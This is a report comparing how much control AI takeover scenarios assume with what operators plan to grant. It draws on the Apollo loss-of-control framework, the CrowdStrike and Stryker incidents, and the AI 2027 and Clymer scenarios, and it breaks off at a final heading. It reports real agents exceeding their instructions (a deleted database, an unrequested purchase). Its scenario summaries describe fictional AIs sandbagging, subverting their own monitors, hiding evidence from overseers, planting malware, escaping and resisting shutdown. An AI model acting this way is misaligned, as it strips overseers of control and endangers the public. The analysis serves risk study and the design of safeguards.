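# How much control AI takeover scenarios assume, and how much operators plan to grant

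## What operational authority is and how the cases are measured

Operational authority is what an AI system is able and permitted to change in live systems without first asking a person. A chatbot that suggests a command for an engineer to type has none. A program that restarts a crashed server overnight without waking an engineer has a little. A system that could install software on every computer in a company and set every employee's access rights would have a great deal.

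How much operational authority AI systems will hold matters to a long-running argument about AI risk. Takeover scenarios, in which a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) seizes power, usually give that AI administrative control of many computers at once. Administrative control is the power to change a computer's software, settings and user accounts, including other users' permissions. In these scenarios the control lasts, and the AI can also switch off human oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. Organisations that plan to use AI in their own operations mostly describe granting it narrower, bounded authority, which covers named actions in one domain and which someone can withdraw.

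This report compares the control that AI takeover scenarios assume with the control that operators plan to grant. It uses two takeover scenarios, five sets of plans and one real intrusion. The plans come from telecom networks; IT operations; power grids and armed forces; the government of the United Arab Emirates; and AI companies. The plans use words like "control" and "autonomy" for quite different things, so the comparison needs fixed terms.

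### Capability and authority

Capability is what a system could do if nothing restricted it. A system can have a lot of capability and little authority, or the reverse. The same model has much more authority with an administrator's login at one company than in a chat window at another. A ten-line script with administrator rights over ten thousand laptops has almost no capability, yet it could erase all of them.

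Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people and pursue misaligned goals, built a framework on this separation. It addresses loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They reviewed 130 works, assessed 40 scenarios, and found 12 concrete enough to plot by the severity of the harm and the difficulty of interrupting it. They found that researchers disagree about which abilities an AI would need to cause such an event and what those abilities consist of (whether the AI must be able to copy itself, for instance), and that nobody has settled the level at which any of them becomes dangerous. So they focused on three things outside the model that an organisation can decide before it switches the system on.

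A deployment context is the combination of a setting and a use. An AI that transcribes archival documents for an army and an AI that helps the same army pick targets share a setting, but only the second counts as high-stakes. Stix and colleagues use that term where a malfunction would probably do severe damage, and where complexity and short reaction times would let one failure set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

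Affordances are the tools, connections and resources through which an AI system can affect the world. A model that can write a persuasive email cannot send it without a mail account. Some affordances let a system gain others. In an example from Stix and colleagues, access to cloud account creation and credential management would let a system allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

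Permissions, the last of the three, are authorisations to use an affordance in a given way. A system might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them. Permission to publish has no effect if the system can't access the site. Operational authority requires both the affordance and the permission, which is why the definition at the start includes both "can" and "may".

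An AI system may be able to do things it is not allowed to do. Stix and colleagues cite a system that deleted an entire database although its user had instructed it not to modify the code. They also cite Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites. It made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before such steps. A restriction that exists only as an instruction or a trained habit holds only as long as the model complies, whereas an account that lacks the right to delete or pay restricts the model whether or not it complies. When an operator describes the limits on an AI system, it therefore matters which kind they are.

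The usual remedy is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. Stix and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical assistant that manages someone's email inbox. The first proposal gives the assistant the mail system, read access to the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. They remove internet access because the user can supply any information a reply needs. They also remove permission to delete emails, because archiving tidies an inbox just as well and lets the user recover the messages.

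Then they narrow what remains. The assistant sees one folder that only the user can fill, or it needs the user's approval before sending each email. On the calendar, it sees when the user is busy or free, but not the details of appointments. It can read the current thread but not the rest of the inbox. It cannot open attachments, or it may download only small files of safer types. Several of these limits make the assistant less useful, as Stix and colleagues concede, and the user has to decide which losses are worth it.

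The framework's designers acknowledge its limits. The inbox is a thought experiment, and the accompanying checklist is based on reasoning and has no record of preventing harm in deployment. Stix and colleagues also expect growing economic and strategic pressure to loosen permissions as models improve. They think more advanced systems may persuade people to grant access or get around the restrictions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction could cause a loss of control.

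### Six questions

Deployment context, affordances and permissions describe an AI system's position well at one moment. They are less useful for describing how widely its authority spreads, how long it lasts and who can end it, which is where takeover scenarios differ most visibly from an ordinary business plan. The six questions below, written for this comparison, cover both the system's position and these features of its authority. No standards body or earlier author has adopted them as a set.

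1. How many machines, organisations and sectors does the authority reach? The count of machines alone can mislead. Ten thousand routers in one company's network answer to one management, while ten thousand laptops in as many small firms answer to nobody in common.

2. May the system read, recommend, act with approval, act alone within limits, or change the limits? These are five steps of increasing authority. Changing the limits belongs at the top because a system that can do it can give itself any of the other four.

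3. How long does the authority last? The term for this is persistence: how long control continues without renewal, including after someone tries to end it. A login that expires after an hour and a standing administrator account may carry the same rights, and they pose very different problems on the day after something goes wrong.

4. Who can revoke it, and how fast? Revocation means withdrawing authority so that no further action is possible. A contractual right to end a service at a month's notice is a weaker answer than a named person with a working switch. The speed matters relative to the speed at which the system acts.

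5. Can the system alter its own monitoring, logs or permissions? If it can, the answers to the other questions become less reliable, since people usually learn what a system reached and did from those same logs.

6. Was the authority granted, accumulated or taken? Authority is granted when someone entitled to do so decides on it. It accumulates when people approve many small extensions and nobody ever approves the total. It is taken when the system gets it by theft, by breaking in or by exploiting a flaw. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the organisation's summary of the framework, draws a similar line between a human-led route, on which developers and deployers hand over broad access deliberately, and an AI-led route, on which the system expands its own. Both may operate at once. A permission that a person grants because the system misled them is partly granted and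 partly taken, and needs both words.

The answers do not combine into a single score. A system with read-only access across a whole government raises concerns about secrecy but hardly any about sabotage. A system allowed to change its own limits deserves attention even if it runs on a single server.

### Who holds fleet-wide control today

Fleet-wide control is administrative control of all or most of an organisation's machines from one point. Large organisations already depend on it, because no IT department can visit fifty thousand laptops one by one. It comes through three kinds of system, all run by people.

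Operational authority is most direct in a central management console. Microsoft (2026) describes its console, Intune, as a way for IT and security teams to deploy applications, enforce security baselines and configure settings at scale on endpoints, meaning the laptops, phones and other devices that staff use. An administrator signs in, selects a group of devices and issues a change. WaterISAC's notice to US water utilities, *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident*, points out that unauthorised access to such a console allows rapid, large-scale actions across an enterprise, such as deploying malicious scripts.

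Identity services hold the list of accounts in an organisation and determine what each account may open. Microsoft's Active Directory, which dates from 1999, is the most widely used. According to joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and Australian and other partners (NSA, 2024), an intruder who gains control of Active Directory gets privileged access to every system and user it manages. The intruder can also change its records to keep that access, and can then log in remotely while bypassing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. On the six questions, control of this one system gives an intruder wide reach, access that may survive attempts to end it, and the power to alter permissions.

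The third kind is the software-update channel, through which a vendor sends new code or settings to every customer that runs its product. A console or an identity service usually covers only one organisation.

In each case the authority belongs to an account or a role, so whoever holds the account has the authority. On 11 March 2026, attackers abused the Intune environment of Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment, to wipe data from thousands of its devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported. An Iran-backed group called Handala claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, according to MassDevice. The attackers did not need to break into each device separately, because the Intune console already had permission to erase them.

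A week later CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, urged other organisations to apply least privilege to administrators as well, so that each administrative role covers only the actions its daily work requires and only the users and devices it concerns. CISA also recommended a setting that requires a second administrator to approve sensitive changes, including device wipes, scripts, configurations and changes to the roles themselves. Approval for role changes is more important in the long run than approval for device wipes, because it prevents someone using a single account from changing that account's limits.

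An AI system with an unrestricted administrator role in such a console would control the whole fleet from its first day. The scenarios' technical assumption, that one actor can change thousands of machines from a single point, therefore requires no new technology. The open questions are who would give an AI that role, under what conditions, and how an AI might obtain it without being given it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

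The largest recent demonstration of an update channel's reach was a faulty update that CrowdStrike released in July 2024, with no attacker involved and no AI system choosing to release it. The update went to Falcon, a security product whose sensor, a program on each customer's computers, watches for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates the sensor. New versions go through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, after which customers can choose to run the latest version or stay one or two versions behind. The second route carries Rapid Response Content, configuration files that define new behaviours for the sensor to look for. This route was designed for speed, and customers had no comparable way to hold the files back.

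On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two new pieces of this content for Windows machines. One contained faulty data, which a checking program should have rejected but let through because of a bug. The company relied on the check because it had stress-tested that type of content in March and four earlier pieces had worked. When the sensor loaded the faulty file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed.

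CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. The next day, Microsoft, which made the operating system but had no part in the fault, estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, under one percent of all Windows machines. If that is about right, the file disabled more than 100,000 machines for every minute it was available. The disruption was much wider than that percentage suggests because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services. Airlines were still recovering the following day.

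The withdrawal stopped the file from spreading. CrowdStrike's alert that day, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), told customers that machines brought online after 05:27 UTC would not crash. The withdrawal did much less for machines that already had the file. A computer that keeps crashing cannot reliably fetch a correction over the network, so somebody had to start it in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explained. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for doing this by hand and sent hundreds of engineers to help customers.

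Many systems were back within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), but the rest took much longer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the number of Windows sensors online at more than 97 percent of its pre-update level on the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99 percent on the afternoon of 29 July. That number normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so it was close to normal by 29 July, nearly eleven days after the file went out. Reaching that point took about two hundred times as long as withdrawing the file. The share of crashed machines back in service on a given day was probably lower than these figures, because they also count sensors on machines that never crashed.

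The 78 minutes measure revocation, which ends a system's power to do anything further. The eleven days measure reversal, which undoes what the system has already done and does not follow from revocation. CrowdStrike's action was not strictly a revocation, because it withdrew one file and kept its channel, but it had the same effect for computers that had not yet received the file. It did not help computers that were already crashing. Recovery was also slow after the hostile attack on Stryker. The company said on the day of the attack that it believed it had contained the incident, but Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reports that it was still restoring systems on 19 March. It declared its manufacturing fully operational, with ordering and distribution restored, only in a regulatory filing of 9 April, four weeks after the attack.

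Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what it was. A user can restore an archived email with a click, and a technician can fix a crashed laptop once they reach it, but wiped data is recoverable only if someone kept a copy. An operator who promises that people can switch an AI system off at any time has answered the fourth question but has not addressed damage the system did before then.

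CrowdStrike's content channel had more authority on the six questions than its purpose would suggest. It reached at least 8.5 million machines in many organisations. CrowdStrike acted on its own within limits it had set, and customers did not approve individual files. The authority lasted for as long as a customer kept the sensor installed and connected. Only CrowdStrike could withdraw a file, and a customer who wanted to stop one could do little except disconnect machines or remove the product. The channel also determined what the sensor looked for, so it controlled part of the monitoring on the computers it could crash. Each customer granted its own share of the authority by installing the software. The power to halt millions of computers in an hour accumulated from these separate, sensible purchases, without anyone having to decide that one company should have it.

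The company's remedies mostly concern the time before a file reaches everyone. It promised to add more checks on new content, stagger releases by starting with a small trial group, monitor each release more closely, and let customers choose when and where they receive such updates. In a staggered release, a faulty file would crash the machines in the trial group, and people would have a chance to stop it while few computers needed repair by hand.

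## AI 2027: a company and a government grant control step by step

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a misaligned AI comes to direct factories, weapons and governments, and people hand it most of that authority. The forecast is a story told month by month through 2027 and more loosely after that. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the "race" ending, in which the AI takes over, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote a second ending.

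*AI 2027* does not claim that events will follow this exact course. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they aimed to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. According to a later note to the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They also warn that everything after 2026 is much less grounded, because from then on AI speeds up AI research in the story. By late 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

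The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain numbers its models from Agent-0 to Agent-5.

### From writing code to guarding the company

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. This finding concerns Agent-2's capability. Its authority at that point covers research work inside the company, and it makes no attempt to leave. In February, Chinese intelligence seizes administrative control using an insider's credentials and steals Agent-2.

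Agent-3 then gains authority through ordinary work, without anyone in the story deciding that it should help run the company. By June, 250,000 copies write, test and release code on their own, while human researchers give high-level feedback and struggle to keep up with the results. Managers also begin to ask Agent-3 how to allocate resources and deal with the government, and they become less sceptical as its short-term advice turns out well.

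In August, government and company officials agree to have an emergency shutdown system for datacentres where anyone detects something suspicious. A month later, Agent-4 has significant control over OpenBrain's day-to-day operation and handles its cybersecurity, because it hacks better than any human and the company fears Chinese infiltration. The main text of *AI 2027* doesn't list Agent-4's accounts or permissions, but defending a company's servers normally requires broad rights over them, so Agent-4 probably has something close to fleet-wide control of one organisation. The principle of least privilege would suggest having Agent-4 look for weaknesses and propose repairs while people, or a separate system, hold the accounts that make the changes. That would be slower, and OpenBrain's leaders believe they have no time to spare.

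OpenBrain can still withdraw this authority, and it has good reason to. Agent-3 checks every line of code and reports suspicious activity to people. It finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) after researchers add random noise to it. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team proposes to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent. Nobody in the story uses the emergency shutdown system, although it seems to have been built for situations like this.

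In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The safety researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain then applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. At this point people can still revoke Agent-4's control if they decide to. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and in the scenario's "slowdown" ending the company does return to a less capable model.

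Agent-4's speed also gives it an advantage. In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of it think at about fifty times human speed, so each copy does roughly a year of thinking every week. If the committee deliberates for a month, Agent-4 has the equivalent of about four years to prepare for the outcome.

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape during these weeks because, as AI 2027 explains, OpenBrain will trust it with more responsibility and let it design the next model as long as it appears loyal. An escaped copy would have to hide and steal computers, whereas OpenBrain supplies Agent-4 with an enormous number of computers. The race ending depends on this calculation. An AI that expected its overseers to shut it down would have much less reason to wait, and the group behind AI 2027 later published a version of the story in which Agent-4 expects to be shut down.

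### More autonomy, with the monitoring still in place

Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose single purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027, after some debate about whether the company can control it. Agent-5 has access to the company's messages and email. It hides evidence that it expects would make the Oversight Committee stop the project, and produces evidence that it expects would make the committee more trusting.

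The AI also says that with more autonomy it could run power plants and datacentres more efficiently, develop profitable products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf, and help the military with defence research and untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain grants more autonomy in all of these areas. The company leaves the monitoring system in place, presumably because this safeguard makes the grant acceptable.

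Monitoring Agent-5 is already close to worthless as a safeguard. Agents 2, 3 and 4 do the monitoring, but the first two are too weak to follow what Agent-5 does, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. A reviewer would therefore need to ask who built the monitors and who can change them, not only whether OpenBrain still monitored Agent-5. Agent-5 also partly takes the control it is granted, because the committee approves the grant on evidence that Agent-5 arranged.

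In December, Cabinet officials, senior members of Congress and military leaders also get direct access to Agent-5, and separate clusters of copies handle classified material. Most of these people consult it for hours a day. It gives them excellent advice, but it slants some of it and trades small favours among them. AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at this point, but that it judges the risk too high because people could probably still "pull the plug". AI 2027 also describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

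In *AI 2027*, officials can still cut the power at the turn of the year, since the chips stay in the same buildings and the scenario describes no new technical barrier. They are no longer willing to do it because they depend on Agent-5, see no clear evidence against it and dismiss the people warning them. The scenario's summary says the AI has captured the government to such a degree that a shutdown is very unlikely.

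Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipate the objection that the scenario requires almost magical powers of persuasion, and say they left such powers out on purpose. Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, and they think the story would still work if it were only as good at these as a typical lobbyist. That seems to understate what Agent-5 needs, because a typical lobbyist could not keep every piece of damaging evidence from a committee that had nearly voted to stop the project a month earlier. Agent-5 can do so largely because earlier grants gave it control over much of what the committee sees.

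### The army, the factories and the robots

By mid-2028 Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy and complete control of OpenBrain's compute, the specialised chips on which AI runs. In August 2027 that compute was 20 percent of the world's total. Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Older models still nominally monitor it, but it has completely subverted the monitoring.

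Agent-5 then gains control of other sectors through a series of official decisions. OpenBrain releases it to the public after making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, showing that it would refuse malicious requests. The safety case covers human misuse, not what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative. Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is using its own AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons to match them within months. Commanders set aside their discomfort about removing people from decisions and speed up its deployment in the armed forces and the arms industry. China's AI is telling Beijing the same thing about the United States, and the two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other.

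The arms race leads both governments to create special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and officials waive the usual rules. Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, which give Agent-5 its first physical means of acting without anyone's continued cooperation.

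In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The Americans remove Agent-5 from all their chips, under international monitoring. This is formally the most thorough revocation of control in the story, but it achieves nothing because the two AIs designed Consensus-1 to pursue their own goals. The zones spread around the world. In early 2030 Consensus-1 still asks for permission to expand into areas where people live, and has little trouble getting it. A few months later, in the middle of the year, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

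### The six questions at three dates

| | September 2027 (Agent-4) | November–December 2027 (Agent-5) | Mid-2028 (Agent-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One company's daily work and cybersecurity | The same company, several new fields of work, and advice to senior officials | All of the company's compute; public use; the military and new industrial zones follow |
| Level of authority | Acts alone within limits | Acts alone within wider limits | Needs permission for high-level decisions, which it almost always gets |
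| Duration | No end date; a committee renews it in October | No end date; officials come to depend on it | No end date; its successor keeps its goals |
| Who can revoke it | Company leaders, then the Oversight Committee, by going back to Agent-3 | Company and government, probably, by cutting the power | The same people on paper, hardly anyone in practice |
| Control over its own monitoring | Runs security, but Agent-3's checks still catch it | Designed much of the monitoring | Has completely subverted it |
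| Origin | Granted, after months of accumulation | Granted, partly on evidence it arranged | Granted, accumulated and taken |

Agent-5's authority becomes dangerous through the changes in the fourth and fifth rows, which happen while its direct control is still mostly inside one company. Its formal level of authority alone would cause little alarm, because even in mid-2028 it needs approval for major decisions, a rule that many cautious business plans also contain.

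The AI's reach is also narrower than the ending might suggest. For most of 2027 it runs things in only one company. It reaches other sectors through a few senior officials, whose decisions bind whole departments and can suspend rules for whole industries. Without such officials' trust, an AI would have to win over or break into thousands of organisations separately, each with its own administrators and passwords. A slower-moving government, or one that kept its advice and its weapons procurement in different hands, would make this route longer, though in the scenario the race with China pushes governments the other way.

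### A variant with three competing companies

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, published a variant of AI 2027 titled *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Steven Veld wrote it, with Lifland and Kokotajlo closely involved in the choices. Its two main changes are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the US government reacts somewhat more competently.

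Competition first leads the companies to release their models sooner. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the model removes a rarely triggered safety check. It knows this could cause overdoses but doesn't tell the engineers, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph immediately takes the model off the market, which prevents further deaths of this kind.

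Competition later makes it easier to shut down Agent-4, because America has another capable model to use. When evidence mounts against Agent-4, the President orders it and Elaris's model to test each other, then orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. OpenBrain terminates the copies on its own machines. But Agent-4 had helped to run the company's cybersecurity and had already let Chinese hackers steal a copy. The stolen copy sends further copies from China to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers, and in November it publishes itself on the open internet.

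Agent-4 then gains authority in many countries within weeks. More than a dozen governments refuse the American terms for access to a safer model and begin using Agent-4, cautiously at first. Many later put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. In countries that don't, it hides backdoors in whatever military software it can reach. Neither Agent-4 nor its Chinese ally gains access to any nuclear command system, and they estimate only about a 10 percent chance of a successful takeover. They settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space.

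The variant weakens the reassuring reading of the original story that people need only vote differently in October. In the variant, Agent-4 has had the security job for weeks by then, and a vote to revoke its authority comes too late to catch every copy. The variant also suggests that full control is harder to reach when no single company or government can grant most of it. Veld's premise of a close race is the more realistic so far.

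### How reality compares with the scenario's pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives 75 percent, but they preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen concern computing power. At 65 percent, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

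They found the race between the leading American companies closer than they had predicted, with a lead of zero to two months instead of three to nine. In the scenario, leaders refuse to pause, citing a foreign rival two months behind. An equally close domestic rival would give them another reason to refuse.

Only two of the graded predictions concern delegated authority, and neither includes a number. The first is that consumer agents would check in with their users, for example before a purchase. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked the passage as correct, but their evidence is that OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent by having it book a trip and that few people used such agents. That evidence doesn't show how reliably agents ask first, and sometimes they don't, as when OpenAI's Operator made an unrequested purchase.

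The second prediction is that coding agents would make substantial changes on their own. The two authors called it fairly accurate because people were using agents with increasing autonomy, and they pointed to the fast growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Growth in use is weak evidence that agents have more authority, because a company can use an agent heavily and still review every change. The scenario's important grants of control, over daily operations and cybersecurity, come in 2027, so the grading for 2025 could not test them.

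The same team has since shortened its timelines, slightly in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) and much more in November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The November update relied on an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI. If METR is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that milestone in August 2027, shortly before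 it hands Agent-4 the security job.

The evidence behind this is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. The two sides are partly using data from different companies, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparable detail.

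Both sides are arguing about capability. Faster progress would bring forward the date when a company could have something like Agent-4, but the company would still have to decide whether to let it run the security team. AI 2027 seems to base its forecast of that decision mainly on judgement and tabletop exercises, and neither side's trend lines are direct evidence about it.

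## Joshua Clymer's two-year scenario: control is taken, not granted

In Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), the AI steals the authority that matters most, whereas in AI 2027 officials approve most of the authority the AI ends up with. Clymer researches technical AI safety at Redwood Research, an independent organisation, and wrote the story in a personal capacity. He calls it his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction, because he doesn't expect AI to progress as fast, or to be as hard to control, as the story portrays.

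In *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Clymer put the chance of an AI takeover at maybe 40 percent and the chance of broadly human-competitive AI within a year at about 30 percent. His scenario is roughly how he imagined events unfolding if both happened. He set the takeover in 2026, and the months he chose have passed without one, so the scenario is now more useful for its account of how a takeover could happen than for its dates.

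### The authority U3 starts with

U3 is the main model of OpenEye, a fictional company. By October 2025 it writes almost all of OpenEye's code. Researchers choose the experiments at first, but soon U3 starts most of them itself, and employees skim at most one percent of them. U3 also handles security, reading every log and proposed code change and checking security camera footage.

OpenEye has ordinary reasons for allowing this. U3 does excellent work, two American rivals are only four months behind, and a Chinese rival is seven months behind. The staff also have some evidence that U3 is loyal. They have trained it to stop cheating on its tasks, and their lie detectors, which seem to work to some extent, raise no alarm. They also stage fake rebellions to check that the copies of U3 acting as monitors report them.

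Earlier models reasoned in words, but U3 reasons in strings of numbers that researchers can decode only in fragments. U3's goals have drifted far from the ones OpenEye intended, and it hides this because it expects OpenEye to retrain it if anyone finds out.

### How U3 takes the data centres

In March 2026, when U3 performs research tasks about a hundred times as fast as human experts, it hides malicious software in OpenEye's code. The software spreads whenever engineers install the code on a new machine, and it gives U3 full command of the machines in OpenEye's data centres. U3 gains this fleet-wide control through OpenEye's own distribution route, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file spread through CrowdStrike's update channel. The staged rebellions no longer protect OpenEye, because U3 can convince the monitoring copies that they are not in a test.

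This theft depends heavily on what OpenEye had already granted U3. An outside attacker would have to get malicious code past the company's defences, whereas U3 writes the code, runs much of the defence, and probably writes some of the software that enforces its own limits. Withholding a permission protects a company much less if the model can rewrite the system that checks permissions.

U3 estimates that if OpenEye discovered the full extent of the damage, people would need nearly six months to clean it up. In the interview, Clymer described this as the AI's first hard power over the company, because a pause that long would seem insane to a company in a race. Six months is longer than OpenEye's lead over its American rivals and would use up most of its lead over the Chinese one. U3 also prepares a cover story that a hacker corrupted it, so that it can admit guilt and offer to help with the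 repairs.

CrowdStrike's customers knew which file to remove, but OpenEye would have to work out which of its computers and records it could still trust.

Clymer doesn't show how he arrived at six months, and the figure gives U3 leverage only if OpenEye decides alone. A government that learned of the intrusion might order the machines shut down regardless of the commercial cost. That decision would be easier if a rival company could supply a replacement, as one does in the three-company variant of AI 2027.

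U3 controls the machines, so it can decide what its overseers see. It dictates the result of every experiment, making promising ways to read an AI's mind look worthless and flawed ones look like breakthroughs. OpenEye was hoping for proof that U3 is loyal, and these false results appear to provide it.

Formal oversight grows at about the same time. From February 2026, a presidential order requires the National Security Agency to test AI companies' security and places government employees on training projects. The United States and China also agree not to deploy dramatically superhuman AI, except for military and some other small-scale research uses. On paper, U3 has far less authority than Agent-5 has at its height in AI 2027, and an inspector checking its official permissions would find little to worry about outside the company.

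### Copies abroad and computers of its own

U3 next secretly abandons its security job and passes a compressed copy of itself to an informant for Israeli intelligence. Within months, copies are running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia, where they build trust before taking control, as U3 did at OpenEye. In Russia, U3 escapes onto the open internet from a hastily built server. It earns money from remote jobs, trading and fraud, and spends all of it on chips. After a few months it has the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips in hidden clusters around the world.

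U3 keeps these clusters small to avoid attention and uses them for jobs that need quick contact with the outside world, such as trading or talking to people. Less urgent work runs in OpenEye's data centres, where more capable copies direct the others. U3 still depends on its developer for much of its computing power, but OpenEye could now switch off every machine it owns without getting rid of U3.

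Even in this story, U3 can't take everything. Rival AIs warn that OpenEye's lie detectors don't work, and one accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials assume the rivals' developers want to slow a competitor. U3 breaks into some data centres and replaces the rival AIs with imitations that share its goals. It leaves other data centres alone because the AIs there defend them too well.

### What U3 needs besides computers

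U3 decides not to wait for heads of state and chief executives to put it in charge. Clymer said in the interview that every day of waiting makes it more likely that OpenEye discovers the misalignment or that a competing AI catches up. Because people have soldiers, aircraft and satellites and U3 has almost nothing physical, it plans to collapse society with a biological weapon and then rebuild industry faster than the survivors can.

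This requires laboratories and people to work in them. U3 founds biotech companies with real boards and employees, who believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and directs them through earpieces. Its biggest bottleneck is experiments that take days, so it runs many tests in simulation instead, but it still needs about four months.

U3 also tries to get the great powers to weaken each other first. It plants false intelligence in Washington and Beijing, then imitates a commander's voice to order an American ship to strike China. The two countries use up most of their conventional long-range missiles within two weeks, but the nuclear war U3 had hoped for doesn't happen.

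Finally, U3 needs places to build, so it prepares hidden bases on every major continent, stocks them with machinery and weapons, and recruits criminal groups and cult leaders to work in them. After it releases the pathogens, Russia surrenders in exchange for vaccines and resistant crops, while the United States and China fight back. By January 2027, only three percent of the world's population is alive. Human workers outnumber U3's robots until 2031.

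Many of these steps depend on people U3 does not command, such as laboratory workers who keep quiet and an officer who believes a forged order. Clymer says his guesses about this part are probably wildly off. His dates also conflict, because the forged order goes out in July 2026 but the pandemic begins in June, two weeks after the war starts. He told his interviewer that other AIs could help prevent such a plot, for instance by tracking shipments of laboratory equipment and watching suspicious biotech companies.

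### The six questions, as OpenEye sees them and as they are

| | What OpenEye has granted, late 2025 | What U3 controls, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One company's code, experiments and security | All of that company's data centres, data centres in other states, and hidden clusters worldwide |
| Level of authority | Acts alone, with hardly any review | Changes its own limits |
| Duration | No end date | Nearly six months to remove from OpenEye, by U3's estimate; no clear end elsewhere |
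| Who can revoke it | OpenEye's managers | OpenEye for its own machines, if it knew; nobody for all copies |
| Control over its own monitoring | Checks logs for the company; copies of U3 monitor U3 | Decides what staff see, including the results of safety tests |
| Origin | Granted, and accumulated as the model improved | Taken, by means of the access OpenEye had granted |

In mid-2026, OpenEye's managers would still give the answers in the first column. An operator usually answers such questions from its own records, and U3 controls OpenEye's. Only an outside check, such as a comparison with machines U3 had never touched, could have revealed the difference.

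### Sable, which starts with less

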